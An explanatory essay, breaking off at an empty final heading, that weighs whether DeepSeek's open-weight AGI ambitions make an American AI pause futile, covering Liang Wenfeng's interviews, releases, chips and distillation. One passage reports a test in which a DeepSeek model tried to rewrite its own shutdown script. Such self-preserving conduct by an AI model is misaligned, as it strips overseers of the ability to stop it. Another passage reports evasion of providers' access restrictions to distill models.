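# Does DeepSeek's open-source AGI commitment make an AI pause futile?

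## What has Liang Wenfeng said about AGI and open source?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, and it lets anyone download its models. Opponents of slowing AI argue that this makes American restraint useless, because someone else will build the technology and spread it anyway.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can do. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A company that releases *open weights* publishes those numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further without asking permission. People usually call this "open source", as does Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Strictly, open source would also mean releasing the training code and data, so that others could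 rebuild the model from scratch. Someone who downloads open weights gets a finished model and, at best, part of what they would need to build the next one.

The *frontier* means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. *Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability to more companies, countries and users. Releasing a model's weights speeds up diffusion, but it moves the frontier only if that model is the most capable yet or helps someone build one that is. In a *unilateral pause*, one country or its companies stop training more capable models, whatever others do. In a *mutual pause*, countries including the United States and China agree to stop together, with checks on compliance.

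DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer (幻方), a hedge fund that Liang, who studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm. By 2021 the fund had grown to more than 100 billion yuan. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), High-Flyer bought far more chips than trading required, including about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors in its second computing cluster, which cost 1 billion yuan. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new, separate AGI organisation DeepSeek.

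### The two Waves interviews

Liang rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that he had given two media interviews by January 2025, both to Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote up both.

In the first interview, published on 23 May 2023, Liang was asked why a quantitative fund would want to train large models. He answered that DeepSeek was going to do AGI, and that his team's question was how, not why. He thought language models were probably a step towards it. He said his motive was curiosity. One conjecture he wanted to test was that human thinking is essentially a language process, in which case human-like AGI might emerge from a language model. He gave no commercial reason, and said he probably couldn't find one if he had to.

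Openness came up only when the conversation turned to the business model. Liang said DeepSeek was thinking of sharing "most of our training results" with the public and combining that with commercialisation. He hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. His statement is weaker than the versions that circulate now, because he was describing what DeepSeek was considering at the time, for most of its results, before it had released any models.

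In July 2024, after DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese developers with a cheap model called V2, Waves asked Liang whether the company would move from open to closed source, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, according to *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. He added that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important.

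Liang gave most of his reasons for open-sourcing when asked about DeepSeek's moat, or lasting advantage over competitors. Rivals could copy V2's new attention design, which cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount, as soon as DeepSeek published it. Liang thought that closed source gives only temporary protection when a technology is disruptive, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's moat as its team's accumulated know-how and innovative culture, which competitors cannot download. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and thought it made a company attractive to work for.

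Liang also favored open source because he wanted other firms to build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek stuck to research. And he thought that China, after some thirty years of relying on technology created by Western communities, should start contributing.

The Chinese text from 暗涌 supports ChinaTalk's translation on the main point. 我们不会闭源 means "we will not go closed source", with no "for now" or "never". The next sentence contains 先, "first", which a suspicious reader could take to mean that priorities might change once the ecosystem exists, but that is weak evidence. The line about culture is translated closely. The translation is slightly off where it has Liang say that openness and papers "do not cost us anything". The Chinese (并没有失去什么) is closer to "we haven't really lost anything", which sounds more like a report on experience so far than a rule.

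Most of these are reasons why openness suits DeepSeek, which makes them easier to believe than a pledge of pure principle, but also conditional. If publishing began to hurt the company, or secrecy began to protect a lead, Liang's 2024 argument would no longer settle whether DeepSeek should stay open.

Liang says nothing about safety or a pause in AI development in either interview, though nobody asked him about them. ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement, which is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, also leaves out safety, along with competition and the stakes for humanity. Liang doesn't make a binding promise about open source either. He cites no charter or contract that would cover DeepSeek's future models, and he never says what the company would do if American labs stopped. ChinaTalk wrote in its introduction to the translation that DeepSeek "has committed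 to open sourcing all of its models", but Liang himself expressed only an intention, which was tentative in 2023 and firm in 2024.

### What DeepSeek has released

So far the company has acted on that intention. It released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as on par with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 on the same terms, according to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 essay from ChinaTalk. By then those models included V3.1 and V3.2 from 2025 and the preview of V4 from April 2026.

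DeepSeek has continued to release open models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, part of Brand and Lambert's (2026) running survey of open models, features V4.1-Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. The only later entry on the company's own list, from 13 November, is a bundle of hosted services such as web search and speech recognition.

DeepSeek's almost two years of consistent releases are decent evidence of its habits. They are weaker evidence of what it would do with a model far better than its rivals' models, because ChinaTalk still credited the United States with the lead in capability in August 2026. An MIT licence applies only to the files released with it, so it doesn't oblige DeepSeek to release its next model.

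### The leaked investor meeting

The closest thing to a third interview is a leaked transcript of the roughly four hours Liang spent with prospective investors in the spring of 2026. The transcript is dated 20 May and surfaced in July.

It seems safe to say that the meeting took place, but the exact wording is much less certain. On 22 May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described the "four-hour meeting" a month before anyone outside could read the transcript. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the text on 23 July as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026), roughly "'Record of Liang Wenfeng's talk' from a WeChat group (full text)". A warning at the top said that the editors had worked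 from a circulating PDF and had not checked it against the recording. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, an AI tool had then tidied it without separating the speakers, and names and figures might be wrong. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

Liang's reaction is some evidence that the record is broadly genuine. Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending a second funding round, as Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. ChinaTalk relays that Liang was furious about the leak.

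If the transcript is right, Liang argued for openness more firmly than he had in 2024. He told the investors that DeepSeek's vision requires open source, and that he could not hold the staff together without that vision. He contrasted this with Zhipu, a Chinese competitor that also publishes models but, he felt, does so under pressure. His commercial argument was that AI might eventually make up about a tenth of the economy, that no company could keep something that large to itself, and that a company that shares and accepts a limited profit is therefore more likely to reach AGI.

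DeepSeek limits its profit by pricing its hosted service to earn back the cost of its hardware in about ten months. Liang reckoned that at that price, outside firms running DeepSeek's free weights could not profitably compete. He conceded that open weights would be a problem for a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, since outsiders would offer the same model for less. So by his account, openness depends on DeepSeek keeping its prices low and staying efficient.

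Liang reportedly thought the very strongest models would also be open, because he could see no benefit in closing them. The Chinese transcript qualifies this with 可能 ("perhaps" or "probably"). The summary that 虎嗅网 printed above the transcript omits the word, which makes his view sound firmer than the transcript supports.

One line in the published text appears to say the opposite, but a transcription error is by far the most likely explanation. In a passage on restraint as a strategy, giving some things up to gain others, the text has 不开源这个事, "this business of not open-sourcing". The same words appear in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited selection of 118 remarks that Tencent's technology desk prepared and the financial site Wallstreetcn carried. Yet Liang goes on to describe a concession of profit that pleases his staff, society and even others in the industry, which fits giving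 models away and makes no sense for withholding them. Another copy in circulation also lacks the 不 ("not").

Liang also set out a route to AGI. He said last year's step was written-out reasoning and this year's is agents that carry out tasks. Next comes continual learning, which would let a model spend two months at a company and pick up the job as a new employee would. After that he expects models that can develop their own successors, a change he thinks will be gradual rather than the sudden break people imagine. Capable robots would come only after that. People who want a pause commonly worry about AI that builds better AI, but ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Investors may not be the likeliest people to raise them, but Liang spoke for most of the time and did not raise them either.

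### The turn to outside money

The meeting was itself a change of course. In July 2024 Liang had told Waves that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese press accounts credit him with a broader principle of "no financing, no listing, no commercialisation". Two years later DeepSeek closed its first external funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of roughly 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, as 华尔街见闻 reports; 36Kr's English version gives sums ten times too large. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a state AI investment fund 1 billion. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China that translated another account of the meeting, includes the judgment that the round breaks his principle.

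Liang's change of position on outside money is weaker evidence about the promise of openness than it first seems. He had never ruled out such money entirely. In 2023 he was already talking to venture capitalists, who wanted quicker returns than research could offer, and in 2024 he ruled out financing only "in the short term". His statement on closed source had no such time limit. Still, observers had treated the refusal of outside money as part of DeepSeek's character, and Liang abandoned it when circumstances changed.

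Liang accepted outside money to keep his team together, which he told the investors was DeepSeek's only non-negotiable interest. He said the round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people because employees now held valuable share options. He says openness also helps keep the team together. If he is right about what his researchers care about, the same motive should lead him to keep the models open. The new shareholders also seem unable to overrule him. On the published figures, everyone other than Liang put in a little over 30 billion yuan, which would buy about 7 percent of the company. A stock-market listing would bring in many more owners, but ChinaTalk reports that he has pushed those plans back again.

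### A condition on the strongest models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company reaffirms its open-weight path but now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and releasing its weights. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek will compare it with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models. Presumably the company reasons that a release adds little danger when an equally capable model is already available.

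TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes restrictions on opening weights, and *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), interprets the document as a possible threshold for open-sourcing stronger models in future. In May, Liang reportedly saw no benefit in closing his best models. By December, his company had said in writing that it might hold some of them back, citing safety, which he had not discussed in either interview.

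A test result may have influenced the timing. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them. The provider runs such guardrails on its own systems, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

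## How did DeepSeek become an argument against pausing AI?

### The reaction to R1

R1 came out hours before Donald Trump's inauguration. A week later, on 27 January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train models, lost more than $500 billion in market value.

Investors had assumed that the best AI would keep needing more of those chips. Now a Chinese company had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 while charging about 2 percent of its price, according to The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment*. Many people also repeated a misleading training cost of about $6 million. That figure covers little more than the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and the cost of building its computing cluster.

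R1 affected opinion for longer than it affected prices. Before its release, many people thought American companies were two to three years ahead. In an interview on 28 January, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House AI and crypto czar, put the lead at three to six months, according to a Fox News summary published in Starkville Daily News as *There is a 'wake-up call' for US to be the leader*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. This matters for a pause because a country could stop for six months and still lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were three months ahead.

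According to the consultancy FGS Global (2025), Trump called the news positive because it meant cheaper AI, but said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes most AI regulation, was delighted that the model was open and called it "a profound gift to the world".

### Chips, rules and pauses

People soon used R1 as an argument in several policy debates, though few of them were discussing a pause. Many were discussing export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, observed that DeepSeek had kept up with the industry's leaders despite the controls. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, downgraded chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. An article in The Diplomat went further than Rinehart, treating Western efforts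 to hold China back as probably futile.

The Diplomat supported this with a line from Liang's 2024 interview, that "moats created by closed source are temporary". This seems to be the only prominent use of Liang's own words this way, and it was used against chip controls, not a pause. Few people, if any, have explicitly used his words against a pause. Opponents of a pause cite DeepSeek's releases, or China in general.

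Others thought R1 strengthened the case for export controls. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls "even more existentially important". He argued that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, so whoever has more chips still gets further. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, called DeepSeek "a wake up call for America" and also asked for tighter controls.

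Sacks used R1 to argue against American regulation, posting on X on 27 January that it showed Trump was right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order, he wrote, "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Biden's order had told federal agencies to study AI's effects and had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not call for anyone to stop training. Sacks's aside about China was also hasty, because China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own for AI companies, as Fortune (2025) pointed out the next day.

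Still, opponents of a pause can reuse that aside. Sacks was complaining that America had accepted a burden that China would not. Opponents could make the same complaint about a halt to training and claim that the halt would achieve nothing.

The most careful writers on the spread of R1 didn't take that step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined the 27 January issue of his newsletter "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". DeepSeek had shown that about 800,000 samples from a strong reasoning model are enough to turn an ordinary good model into one that reasons. OpenAI had hidden o1's written-out reasoning, which made such samples hard to collect, but once R1 was free to download, anyone could produce them. Clark (2025) concluded in *Import AI 397* that this sort of control had "become moot" and that capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

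Clark's ratchet metaphor implies that AI progress can't be undone, but not that it will continue, and he made no claim about what would happen if the leading labs stopped. He also didn't think governments should give up. In June 2025 he told a House committee that AI was "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem" (Clark, 2025). He said DeepSeek's models carried the same risks of misuse as American ones but lacked their safeguards, and he wanted decisive action so that America would prevail.

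Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, came closer to saying that the technology is coming anyway. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he argued that superhuman AI will be easier and cheaper to build than most people think, and that nobody will monopolise it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that one company can keep AGI to itself, but a technology that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to invent.

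The clearest early statement about a pause came from Vice President JD Vance. In an episode of the podcast *Interesting Times* that RealClearReligion (2025) posted on 21 May, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. He was worried about China in general, not DeepSeek or open weights. He also left the question open, so people who cite him as having ruled out a pause overstate what he said.

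### The argument in full

Nobody quoted so far made the whole case. Assembled from their pieces and put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. **DeepSeek is trying to build AGI.** Liang had been saying so since 2023. R1 made the ambition more believable, though a good reasoning model is a long way from proof that DeepSeek can achieve it.
2. **DeepSeek publishes what it builds.** R1 supported this well. DeepSeek gave away the weights of its best model and described how it had trained it.
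3. **Nobody can recall published weights.** This was already true of Meta's Llama models and every other open release. R1 made it matter more, because R1 was close to the frontier and people could use it to improve other models.
4. **DeepSeek can reach the frontier without American labs.** R1 did not test this. OpenAI had shown o1 about four months earlier, so DeepSeek knew that such a model was possible and roughly what it should be able to do.
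5. **Nobody will stop DeepSeek.** R1 had no bearing on this. It depends on what Beijing and Washington decide, separately or together.
6. **So American restraint changes only who leads, and AGI arrives regardless.**

R1 therefore gave good support to the claims about publishing but none to the claims about independence and politics. It was evidence that DeepSeek could follow other labs very quickly, but nobody could tell from it what DeepSeek would do with no one ahead. This is easy to miss because a model that appears suddenly at a fraction of the price makes its developer seem not to need other labs.

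Sacks also supplied some of the evidence against this argument. The day after his post about Biden's order, he told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the clip that MRC Free Speech America (2025) transcribed, he described training a student model to imitate a parent model's reasoning by using the parent's answers to millions of questions, and said the parents in this case were OpenAI's models. If he was right, an American pause would leave DeepSeek with no new American models to distill. This doesn't contradict his complaint about Biden's order, which, unlike the argument against a pause, doesn't require DeepSeek to be independent of American models.

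The argument also leaves out how long DeepSeek would take. Suppose it would reach AGI on its own, but three years later than American companies would have. An American pause would then give the world up to three more years to work on safety, which is roughly what many supporters of a pause want. To prove a pause futile, an opponent has to show that DeepSeek would reach AGI nearly as soon as the American companies would have.

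The words "only who leads" in the last step obscure a disagreement. Vance feared that China would lead, so for him a pause that gave China the lead would be worse than futile. Opponents of a pause therefore have two objections, that it would fail to prevent AGI and that it would hand AGI to a rival, and these need different evidence. The second could be right even if DeepSeek never published another model.

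### Connor Leahy's opposite conclusion

Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, accepted much of this account of R1 but wanted the opposite policy. Soon after the release, he argued in the Spectator article *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher* that without restrictions, any American innovation would reach other countries, including rogue states, "after only a few months". He said any lead would therefore be "a fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with countries monitoring one another, and compared it to the rules on chemical weapons and human cloning.

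He reasons that if nobody can control a capability after its release, the only time to control it is before anyone creates it. Clark's ratchet fits this argument at least as well as it fits the case against a pause. Someone who believes that released models can't be recalled, and that a sufficiently capable one would be a catastrophe, has a strong reason to prevent that model from being trained.

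Leahy and the opponents of a pause disagree about where AI innovations come from. Leahy says they mostly start in America and leak to other countries, and that countries such as North Korea "piggyback" on work in the US or China. If he is right, stopping American research would slow everyone, but stopping it alone would achieve much less if DeepSeek can produce the next advance itself. Leahy's proposed ban is meant to work in either case because it would also cover China, but it depends on an agreement that does not exist.

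He also described R1 as a collection of engineering tricks with no deep breakthrough or "secret sauce" behind it, and said other teams could easily copy the methods. That makes his own task harder, because inspectors would have more trouble controlling tricks that many teams can find than a breakthrough that only one team can make. Chemical weapons are at least a precedent for a treaty with inspections, but human cloning is a poor one, since no binding worldwide treaty forbids it.

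Leahy was hopeful about the US government. He thought Trump was well placed to strike a global deal and counted Sacks among the people around Trump who were concerned about AGI.

### The September 2026 slowdown call

Twenty months later the heads of the leading American labs asked for a slowdown, and Trump and Sacks turned them down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit that week, warning that AI could grow out of control and end the world. On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google supported a coordinated slowdown the same day.

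Trump answered on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On Monday he wrote on Truth Social of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China", as quoted by Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*.

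Trump wanted America to win. He wasn't arguing that AGI will arrive whatever America does. Because he didn't believe in the danger, he had no need to show that a pause would fail to avert it.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more open to safety measures and said there should be "some guardrails". But he also said a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said it was important to stay ahead. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) said that the "global pacing" Amodei wanted, in cooperation with China, would mean "ceding the American edge". This doesn't quite follow, because if both countries slowed by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead. The conclusion would follow only if China cheated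 or refused, and the editorial doesn't argue that it would do either.

Sacks, who by then had left the czar's job and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, told the labs that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. That is a surprising answer if you expect him to call a pause futile. He objected to what the labs asked for in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, lists an exemption from antitrust law, which Sacks said would let them form a cartel, and an approval process for new models. He thought product liability and customers already gave the companies enough reason to be careful. He also told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

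Sacks may well have been calling a bluff. But taken at face value, his advice nearly reverses the argument from DeepSeek, because it assumes that the American labs determine how fast AI advances and that superintelligence won't appear soon if they decline to build it.

The objection that relied most on open weights came on 16 September, in Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Leavy pointed out that Amodei wanted every new model to have an owner who could pull it back if something went wrong, which is impossible once the weights are public. He feared that such rules would cripple American open models and leave developing countries to build on Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen, which had three billion downloads in six months. His argument was about market share, and he did not claim that Chinese labs would reach superintelligence alone.

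### Does the argument still need DeepSeek?

DeepSeek does not come up in any of these September remarks. By then it was no longer the obvious Chinese example. Moonshot, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, Zimmermann (2026) presented the release as a sign that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 also drew comparisons with Sputnik, as R1 had.

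The argument that nobody can recall open weights also returned, this time in defence of Chinese models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary opposing a US ban on such models, says that developers outside the US would keep using them. It also warns that a ban would undo "delicate and necessary progress" in safety talks with Beijing, which implies that cooperation is still possible. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports a related point that Sacks made on the All-In podcast that month. He said a downloaded model is "not a Chinese model anymore", because American firms can run it on their own machines and train it further. He named the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines as two firms that had done so with Kimi K2.5.

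The argument about spread is stronger now that it no longer depends on DeepSeek. In January 2025 a sceptic could answer that Liang might change his mind. If he did so now, Moonshot and Alibaba would still be releasing weights, and the safety conditions DeepSeek adopted in December 2026 bind neither company. DeepSeek remains useful to opponents of a pause mainly because Liang says so plainly that he aims to build AGI and intends to publish.

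The extra companies add less to the rest of the argument. They all operate under the Chinese government, which could restrain them together. Their number also doesn't show that any of them can lead. Having several labs gives China more chances of finding the next advance without American help, but if they all progress mainly by following American models, an American pause would slow them all.

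## If American labs stopped, how far would DeepSeek get without them?

Copying a released model costs almost nothing, but making a better one requires chips for the final training run, usually far more chips for earlier experiments, and researchers who know which experiments to run. Progress beyond the released models during an American pause would depend on what DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals could invent with their own chips.

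### The shortage of chips

DeepSeek's new money has not ended the chip shortage Liang complained of in 2024, according to a leaked, unconfirmed transcript of his 2026 investor meeting, which the Chinese financial site Gelonghui hosts in full. In it, he says DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it added in the previous month or two, and does its work with about a twentieth of American compute. He attributes even the difference in talent to this shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

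Liang said the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, the weights a model uses for each piece of text it produces, while the largest Chinese models have tens of billions. Training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan it was raising. He thought it might pass the Americans in a few chosen areas, but that passing them across the board was "not realistic" while they had at least ten times the compute.

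Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But outside estimates also show a large gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the American advantage at about ten times, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

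The gap looked much smaller in January 2025, when Amodei examined the $6 million claim. He cited a report, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. That would have been a third to a half of what a major American lab had. He also thought V3's low training cost was roughly on trend. The cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, which he counted as another factor of two, so an eightfold saving was normal. He judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

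Amodei's chip count now looks too high. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of only 20,000 H-series chips after a large delivery in 2026, it probably had far fewer than 50,000 when it trained R1, even allowing for the weaker chips in the earlier count. That makes R1 more impressive than Amodei thought. His forecast has held up better. He expected export controls to widen the gap greatly with the next generation of computing clusters, and Liang's "one-twentieth" suggests they did. Amodei also thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 2 percent of one million.

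### Ways round the shortage

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. This has some support, since Epoch AI's staff estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though their figure for o1 is a guess. But Alexander thinks neither DeepSeek's models nor Moonshot's Kimi K2 gives strong evidence that China uses compute more efficiently.

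An efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, and American labs can read DeepSeek's papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of chips, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

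But that analysis is about beating rivals who are still advancing. If the American labs paused unilaterally, DeepSeek could pass them even if it never moved faster than they used to. Its compute gap might slow it down, but that isn't evidence that it would stop.

DeepSeek can also get more chips. Liang told the investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation, and that it expected large deliveries over the following months, nearly all from Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that they can't legally import. A pause on training would not close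 either route, and it might widen both, since Nvidia would need new buyers for chips that American labs no longer wanted.

Huawei is the legal alternative. Liang estimated that four of its Ascend 950s match one Nvidia GB300, with a lag of about two years. He expected software for Huawei's chips to stop being a problem within a year, and production to fall short for about three years, but perhaps not for five. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, expecting Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Huawei's output to stay far behind, at first because China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory.

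Still, the 200,000 Ascend 950s that Liang wanted for one very large model are about a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most of Huawei's 950s are a variant with slower memory, designed for running models, so they would be a poor substitute for chips suited to training. But Beijing could probably gather enough chips for one such training run if it chose a single company to do the run. Liang objected that DeepSeek could force a run of that size but couldn't do enough research beforehand to do it well.

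He was more hopeful about the research he thinks matters most. Continual learning, his next step towards AGI, is still unsolved everywhere, and exploring it takes ideas and very few chips. He called this "having a lucky dip", as translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will succeed. If he is right, DeepSeek could find the next big advance first, with or without American labs. It would then have to show that the idea works in large models, and the chip shortage would again be a problem.

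### What DeepSeek gets from American labs

If chips alone determined the lag, DeepSeek would be further behind than it is. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could train a model as good as today's best in about 20 months, and a lab with a twentieth could do so in about 26. DeepSeek's growing stock of chips would shorten the wait, so Alexander's estimate of one to two years seems reasonable. Yet outside measurements of the lag are all below nine months. DeepSeek's engineering may explain part of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from having American labs to follow.

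Part of that help is knowing what is possible. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. Followers still have to work out the details, but knowing that the goal is achievable saves them many failed attempts.

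Distillation gives more direct help. Besides supplying answers to train on, the stronger model can grade the follower's own attempts.

In a letter to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs and had got round OpenAI's restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

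Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric. It also asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

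DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the total and under a fifth of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to turn ordinary models into reasoning models in 2025. So the number of Claude exchanges can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and its figure leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI. Each grading exchange may also be more useful than an ordinary answer.

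Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter controls, so it has a motive to believe this. In reply, a memo from Fudan University (2026) argues that the aim is to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much distilling American models helps the Chinese labs.

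Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that stronger models' outputs are very useful for giving a model its first reasoning ability, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them wouldn't hamper the labs massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects only a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for giants like ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. By that reasoning, DeepSeek is among the more exposed because it is independent, although by Anthropic's count it relied on Claude the least of the three labs.

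These arguments are mostly about cutting off access, which a pause wouldn't do. American companies could keep selling the models they already have, and DeepSeek could keep learning from them. Chinese labs could also learn from one another, since the best open models now serve as teachers too, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. But they would no longer get new, stronger American models to learn from. Epoch AI thinks that copying and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, and that only its own innovations can take it past the frontier. DeepSeek would therefore probably reach the frozen frontier at about its present pace and then slow down.

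### How far behind is DeepSeek?

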